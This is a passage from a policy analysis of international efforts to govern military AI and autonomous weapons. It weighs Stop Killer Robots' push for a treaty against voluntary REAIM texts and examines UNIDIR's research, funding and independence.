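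The two organisations held similar views on the next step. In *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (August 2026), Stop Killer Robots also supported the CCW draft as a starting point, but wanted negotiators to add a ban on weapons that target people. It counted 130 countries in favour of a treaty and more than 70 ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft, including 66 parties to the CCW. It thought one year of negotiations would be enough.

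The campaign suggested that if the parties could not reach consensus, a state could propose a new protocol under Article 8 of the convention, and a majority of at least 65 parties could then bring about a negotiating conference. The 66 would be just enough, but a government that is ready to negotiate on a text has not necessarily agreed to go ahead over the objections of others.

### The objections to "responsible AI"

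Stop Killer Robots has directly criticised both voluntary initiatives, mainly because they are not binding. *The story so far*, the campaign's timeline of progress towards a treaty, calls the Political Declaration "feeble" and its commitments among the weakest that any state has proposed in UN discussions. That entry is about the declaration's launch in February 2023, so the criticism applies to the first version of the text.

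The campaign took a similar view of REAIM. During the A Coruña summit, Stop Killer Robots (2026) complained that the Hague and Seoul texts contained no binding rules, nor even advice to states that new ones were needed. It expected the summit to produce more "unenforceable guidelines".

Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs answered in *Summit 2026* that the summit should turn principles into "effective and tangible measures". *Pathways to Action* is harder to dismiss as vague because it includes specific measures, such as audit trails, but REAIM cannot make states carry them out.

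A treaty would not bind everyone either, because states can refuse to join. Stop Killer Robots accepts this and urges willing governments to go ahead without the others, arguing that those who join would have legal duties. In *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the CCW group in March, the campaign asked delegates to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from the opening of one part of the draft. Those words make the measures that follow appear separate from the law.

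Some critics also fear that talk of ethics will obscure existing law. In *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026) write that delegates at the UN's informal exchanges on military AI in June 2026 mostly treated human rights as an ethical matter, even though human rights law is binding and also covers research, procurement and peacetime data collection. Joris works for the free-expression group ARTICLE 19, and the other two work for Privacy International. They argue that ethical principles can inform the use of AI but cannot replace law. Defenders of the voluntary texts can reply that the Political Declaration and REAIM's documents also call for compliance with international law, but the critics complain that practical discussions often leave out human rights law despite this general commitment.

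Another objection is that the phrase "responsible AI" takes adoption for granted. The Stop Killer Robots Youth Network (2026) said at the June exchanges that the question was whether military AI systems "are acceptable", not whether they are possible. The Stop Killer Robots campaign also doubted that the reported uses of AI in Gaza could meet the UN's definition of responsible use.

REAIM's expert commission, GC REAIM, starts from a different premise. Its *Submission of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence* recognises both opportunities and challenges in military AI and calls for responsible governance on that basis. The ICRC's view that decision support may sometimes protect civilians gives this position some support, but only for particular systems that pass demanding tests. It does not show that armed forces should adopt AI wherever they can.

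Another concern is that voluntary initiatives may draw effort away from a treaty. Stop Killer Robots hints at this in its timeline, which contrasts the "feeble" Declaration with growing momentum for new law. In resolution 79/239, the UN General Assembly noted the need for "complementarity" between its discussions of military AI and those on autonomous weapons.

Supporting a voluntary text does not rule out supporting a treaty, and some supporters of REAIM have pursued both. Spain was among 42 states that declared themselves ready in September 2025 to move towards negotiations on the basis of the CCW draft, and it hosted the REAIM summit five months later. At that summit, according to heise online's *Artificial Intelligence*, Denise Garcia of REAIM's Global Commission called for binding international rules on lethal autonomous weapons. A government could still cite a voluntary text as a reason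 to delay a treaty.

Participants in the June exchanges considered options ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, but they reached no consensus, the Arms Control Association (2026) reported. The Youth Network told them that voluntary guidance alone would not be enough. It also asked for transparency, testing and auditability, which the voluntary texts promote too. The United States and Israel did not actively participate, according to Joris and colleagues.

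### UNIDIR's research for the CCW talks

UNIDIR began researching autonomous weapons before governments opened their talks in Geneva. By 2021 it had produced 15 in-depth studies, largely on questions that the CCW group considered relevant, according to its own list of publications. The second paper in its early series, from 2014, examined the strengths and weaknesses of meaningful human control as a way to frame the discussion and compared it with other approaches.

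Several later studies are relevant to the ICRC's concern about unpredictable weapons. A 2016 paper on accidents suggested that pairing people with machines would not by itself prevent unintended harm. *The Black Box, Unlocked* (2020) examined what it means for military AI to be predictable and understandable, and how much of each is appropriate in a given use. *Known Unknowns* (2021) described how the harsh and hostile conditions of war can deprive autonomous systems of the data they need, which leads to failures that are inevitable but impossible to anticipate. This supports the view that testing cannot remove every risk. But *Known Unknowns* also considers technical and policy solutions, and a reader could use it to argue for tighter limits as well as for a ban.

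UNIDIR has also worked more directly with the people involved in the talks. To give negotiators a common base of knowledge, it ran regional tabletop exercises between September 2020 and June 2021, in which 198 experts from 75 countries discussed the effects of autonomy at different steps of the targeting process. In 2023 it compared the proposals that states had submitted to the CCW group up to the end of 2022, under eleven themes, and identified where states agreed and where they needed to talk further. Delegations for and against a treaty could use this work.

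*Modernizing Arms Control* (2020) went further towards recommending regulation. The UNIDIR study explored why states may need to regulate AI in military decision-making, which it placed in a grey zone between AI-enabled weapons and military uses of civilian AI. Stop Killer Robots widened its own work to include decision support five years later. The study examined familiar tools for such regulation but did not call for a particular treaty.

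### Ties with the two organisations

UNIDIR's documented ties with the ICRC on this subject are mostly personal or occasional. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, was once a legal adviser to the ICRC and represented it at the UN Human Rights Council. Yasmin Afina of UNIDIR and Mohamed Sheikh-Ali of the ICRC spoke on the same panel about AI in warfare, recorded in Digital Watch's *WS #184 AI in Warfare*, but the moderator and organiser came from another group, NetMission.Asia. There is no known joint UNIDIR–ICRC research project on autonomous weapons.

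The ICRC's links with Stop Killer Robots are easier to document. ICRC representatives spoke at the campaign's side events in May and October 2025, and the campaign says it works closely with the ICRC towards a binding framework. The campaign's executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, used to work at the ICRC.

UNIDIR has a much smaller place in Stop Killer Robots' account of its own work. Apart from a list of acronyms, the campaign's *Annual Report 2025* mentions UNIDIR only once, noting that members of the campaign's Youth Network presented a poster at UNIDIR's first Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics. The report mentions no partnership with the institute and no use of its research.

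UNIDIR does not appear to have published a position for or against a treaty on autonomous weapons. In 2026 it launched a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security, whose work includes autonomous weapons. UNIDIR promises that the centre will provide "impartial analysis" and a "neutral" space for discussion, but does not say in its description of the centre whether states should negotiate a treaty.

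UNIDIR's staff do express views. At the June exchanges, Giacomo Persi Paoli, who heads its security and technology programme, advised states to build on their existing frameworks for AI in general rather than start from scratch. This leaves open whether new rules should be binding. Geiss has called AI the most urgent issue in global security and asked, "are we going to let machines target and kill humans?" The joint appeals address the same danger, but Geiss does not go on to call for a ban or a treaty. Guterres does call for a treaty, but UNIDIR is autonomous, so his appeals do not commit it.

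## Where the positions part: forum, legal force and independence

Governments that agree on the dangers of military AI still disagree about where to discuss them and whether voluntary commitments change anything. UNIDIR has collected much of the evidence on both questions. Some of the governments whose initiatives it studies also fund its work, which raises the question of how far readers can rely on that evidence.

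### Inside or outside the UN

When states looked back on the first two REAIM summits during the 2025 regional consultations, a significant number of them, from several regions, doubted that talks between governments could continue for long outside the UN. Afina records their reasons. The UN is open to all its members and has clear rules of procedure, while REAIM's hosts choose whom to invite. Governments with few diplomats and little money wanted to save both for UN meetings. Some participants saw REAIM as led by the West and worried about double standards.

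Other complaints were about organisation. A few states had commented online on a draft of the Seoul Blueprint, but a few others said they first saw the text at the summit, which left little time for approvals at home. Sometimes two ministries of the same government received separate invitations and argued over them. Participants also mentioned visa problems and the reliance on English. REAIM's hosts could fix all of this without moving the talks to the UN.

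A number of Latin American and Caribbean states objected to the substance of the Blueprint, fearing that its paragraph on human control over nuclear decisions would help to legitimise nuclear weapons. The region has a nuclear-weapon-free zone and a long record of opposing such weapons. Participants from other regions wanted REAIM to do more on AI and nuclear weapons, and called the subject a "low hanging fruit". The outcome document from A Coruña has no nuclear paragraph. The omission may have been a concession to the Latin American and Caribbean states, but their consultation took place only eight weeks before the summit, and the omission could equally have suited a nuclear power.

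States that supported REAIM valued its informality, which let them talk to companies about the latest technology and how to put principles into practice. Many governments kept coming to the consultations even though they had not endorsed the Blueprint.

Moving the talks to the UN would not resolve a deeper disagreement between states. Some thought that international talks should not encourage the use of lethal force and should concentrate on preventing AI from making weapons more lethal. Others thought that, given how wars are now fought, developing military AI was itself the "responsible" thing to do, provided that it complied with international law.

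Afina's account rarely names or counts the states behind an opinion, and relies on phrases such as "a number of participants". This may have helped people to speak freely, but it makes the strength of each view hard to judge.

### The June exchanges and the October vote

Most states at the UN's informal exchanges in Geneva, held from 15 to 17 June 2026, wanted a new UN process on military AI, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*. Many saw an open-ended working group, which any member state can join, as the obvious choice. Several said it should concentrate on specific topics, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems. This fits what UNIDIR had reported from the consultations the year before, though it is only a partial check.

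The major powers were less united. China supported a new process. Russia said it could accept one that worked by consensus and included all the big powers. It called REAIM, to which it had never been invited, "destructive". The United States did not attend, as Klare (2026) also noted in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. It had voted for the first UN resolution on military AI in 2024 but against the second in 2025, when its delegation warned of an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

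Much depends on how a UN forum would make decisions. Russia proposed the UN Disarmament Commission, where every member state has a seat and any one can block a result. A working group that decided by majority could act over Russian or American objections, but perhaps without either country taking part. Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might make both more willing to join. The CCW talks have had such a rule for more than a decade, and their record shows the drawbacks it can have.

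On 30 October 2026 the First Committee adopted a third Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI, with 171 states in favour. *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* (Nguyen, 2026), an article on the South Korean government's website, reports that the resolution provides for a "structured dialogue" on responsible military use. The 2025 resolution had received 167 votes in the full Assembly. Most governments evidently want the UN to have a role in this issue, but a dialogue could lead to anything from a treaty to more talks.

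REAIM will continue alongside the UN dialogue. Kenya announced in Geneva that it would host a fourth summit in Nairobi in April 2027. REAIM's founders also sponsor the UN resolutions, so they evidently do not see the summits and the UN dialogue as alternatives. The research centre HCSS likewise argues that forums can reinforce one another if they coordinate. Just Security, however, warns of "process fatigue", because even large states struggle to keep up with all the UN's working groups. Attendance in Nairobi and at the UN dialogue will be a better guide than either argument to whether the two can work in parallel, especially if small delegations or companies attend only one.

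### UNIDIR's new Centre

UNIDIR launched its Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security on 17 June, the last day of the exchanges, and held its second Global Conference on AI, Security and Ethics in Geneva over the next two days. In UNIDIR's *A new home for AI governance* (2026), an interview published for the launch, Robin Geiss said that plenty of work was being done on AI governance, but too much of it ran in parallel without connecting. Geiss wanted better coordination, not a single framework. UNIDIR promises that the Centre will "complement — not duplicate" other initiatives by keeping work going between summits and helping developing countries take part.

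Much of the Centre is existing UNIDIR work on AI brought together under one name, including the RAISE round table, the yearly conference, the industry framework and the policy portal. Counting it as a completely separate initiative would therefore exaggerate the duplication.

The Forum is a real addition, open to governments, companies, international organisations, academics and civil society. UNIDIR planned to launch it on 22 October. Two days earlier, Geiss was "vague" about exactly what it would do, according to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026). That same week, UNIDIR was starting separate work on the misuse of AI by armed groups. Geiss said these groups were already using AI for planning and logistics.

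The Forum comes closest to duplicating REAIM. States told UNIDIR that they valued REAIM for its informality and its access to industry, and the Forum offers something similar all year round under a UN institute. REAIM would still have a political role, since ministers can endorse a text at its summits. Its organisers could also focus on bringing governments from the global South together with the companies that build the technology, as Just Security recommends.

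So far, most of the evidence that the Centre links the initiatives is UNIDIR's own description of the Centre's purpose. In November UNIDIR (2026) announced an event to review the first six months, but UNIDIR itself runs the Centre. The evidence would be more convincing if Kenya and the organisers of the UN dialogue used the Centre to divide the work between them, and if small delegations had fewer meetings to attend as a result.

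### Do voluntary commitments change conduct?

In 2025 several participants told UNIDIR that the Hague and Seoul texts had informed their national policies and strategies on military AI. They also said REAIM had informed their "Article 36" reviews, in which a state checks whether a new weapon would break international law. (The name comes from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions.) Some credited REAIM with getting different parts of government to work together on data security and certification.

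If this is right, REAIM has already reached the officials who assess weapons. But the claims come from participants at meetings convened by REAIM's hosts, and no outside body checks them. Afina describes REAIM's impact but gives no example of a weapon that a state redesigned or rejected because of it.

REAIM's effect on national policy is also hard to isolate. States that already had a national policy on AI said it had made the texts easier to endorse, so endorsers might have better policies than other states even if REAIM had made no difference.

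Participants also worried that each government would carry out only the parts of a non-binding text that it liked, particularly as the texts set no higher expectations for states with advanced AI than for those without. Staff turnover adds to the problem, because an official who understands the commitment may move to another post before the next summit.

Political support can disappear quickly. The United States did not endorse the A Coruña text and, according to Just Security, has suspended work on its own Political Declaration. American forces may still test their systems as carefully as before, since the Defense Department can keep the same tests under its own directives. If so, it is unclear how much the Declaration added.

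Researchers could learn more from defence ministry records than from another round of interviews. They would need contracts and review procedures from before and after a state endorsed a REAIM text, and similar records from states that did not endorse one. The audit trails and incident reports that REAIM now asks for would also help. Governments are unlikely to publish all of this, but even summaries would be better than the existing evidence.

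### Do they delay binding rules?

In early September 2026 the CCW talks agreed on a text, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), but agreement seems to have required concessions. In *US and Russia Led Efforts to Drop 'Human Review Safeguards'*, Yu (2026) writes that American and Russian diplomats reworked the draft during the last 15 hours and removed wording that required AI weapon systems to operate in a "predictable and reliable" way. Yu was relaying a report based on anonymous sources, so the details are uncertain. If they are correct, the talks dropped language on one of the ICRC's main concerns before anyone had decided whether the result would be binding.

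Support for action on autonomous weapons nevertheless grew. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports that 163 states voted for the resolution on the subject in the First Committee that autumn. The year before, 156 states had voted in favour.

The CCW Review Conference followed in Geneva from 16 November. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reported that Guterres, in a video message, urged delegates to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed that the parties open negotiations. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

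After arguing overnight over a few words, the parties agreed early on 21 November to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, but left open whether it would be legally binding. The United States, Russia and Israel had opposed binding rules, and Russian objections to the rules of procedure had forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that the glass might be half empty, the Associated Press reported. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters that the outcome was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

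It is hard to blame REAIM for this. Russia was never part of it, and all three opponents had voted against even holding the informal exchanges on military AI. They did not need to cite a voluntary alternative to resist the treaty. The charge of delay may be stronger for 2023, when Washington was still promoting its Declaration.

Voluntary texts could have a less visible effect on governments in the middle. A foreign ministry that has endorsed a declaration may feel it has done enough and put less effort into a treaty it still officially supports. The First Committee votes can't rule this out, because voting for a resolution requires very little of a government. They also don't show that voluntary texts help. Support for the autonomous-weapons resolution rose while REAIM was active, but the spread of such weapons in Ukraine and elsewhere could explain the rise just as well.

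The next two years should provide better evidence on the view that voluntary work prepares the way for law. Negotiators might borrow REAIM's measures on testing or audit trails for a binding text, which would support that view. Governments might instead cite their voluntary commitments as a reason not to adopt one.

Supporters of a treaty also have to decide how long to wait for consensus. If at least 65 of the 98 states belong to the CCW, supporters could try the majority route that Stop Killer Robots has suggested. Reuters reported that some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the present framework. The treaty debate therefore also raises the question of forum, but here the advocates of binding law may have a reason to leave an established UN process.

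### Who pays UNIDIR

South Korea and Spain funded Afina's study of the 2025 consultations. Czechia, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland and Microsoft support the UNIDIR programme that carried it out. All three governments that have hosted a REAIM summit therefore helped pay, directly or through the programme, for an assessment of their own initiative. UNIDIR had also facilitated the meetings the study describes.

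The Centre has a wider group of backers. Geiss said in October that it had received money from all five major nuclear powers: the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France. ABC News did not report the amounts. American support for this work appears to be new.

Funding from rival governments makes UNIDIR less dependent on any one of them, but it could also make the institute cautious about subjects that divide its funders, such as a treaty on autonomous weapons. UNIDIR's silence on that treaty is weak evidence that funding has this effect, because an institute meant to serve all states would have reason to stay out of the argument regardless of its funding.

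Microsoft funds UNIDIR's technology programme and also contributes to the voluntary guidelines for industry, so a company is helping to pay for an institute that is drawing up expectations of companies. The UN human rights office is also involved in the guidelines, which gives a second institution a say in them.

UNIDIR's formal safeguards include its autonomy under its statute, a board that reviews its work plan, and notices that authors alone are responsible for their views. Such a notice means a funder doesn't have to answer for what an author writes, but readers can't learn from it who chose the questions. Afina's report also went through review. The reviewers included Giacomo Persi Paoli (then head of the programme responsible for the report), other UNIDIR staff, and three people not listed as staff, one of them anonymous.

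UNIDIR (2026) also describes its yearly conference as a platform for "independent, neutral and expert-led dialogue", with participants from all five UN regional groups. UNIDIR's work with Chinese experts through RAISE gives some support to this claim.

The best evidence of UNIDIR's independence is that it published criticism of REAIM that its funders are unlikely to have welcomed. Afina reports the charge that REAIM is Western-led, complaints about late drafts and the view that REAIM must leave more room for the UN. The June exchanges suggest that this last view was genuinely held. It was also fairly easy for a UN institute to publish, since UNIDIR stands to gain if more of the work moves to the UN.

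Elsewhere Afina is generous to REAIM. The report praises the "tremendous value" of the regional consultations and treats new national strategies as proof of their effect, although the main evidence is participants' own statements. It also records requests for a neutral, independent channel to industry, and for REAIM to acknowledge UNIDIR's guidelines on national strategies. Within months UNIDIR was offering such a channel through its industry framework and the Forum. UNIDIR was therefore reporting demand for services it also supplies, although states may well have wanted them.

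Nobody appears to have publicly accused UNIDIR of favouring REAIM. Russia's attack in June was on the summits, and according to Geiss, Russia helps to fund the Centre. Whether funding has influenced UNIDIR's findings remains an open question. UNIDIR could partly answer it by publishing its grant agreements and stating whether funders see drafts or suggest topics. Researchers not funded by REAIM's hosts could also interview the same governments and compare the answers with UNIDIR's.
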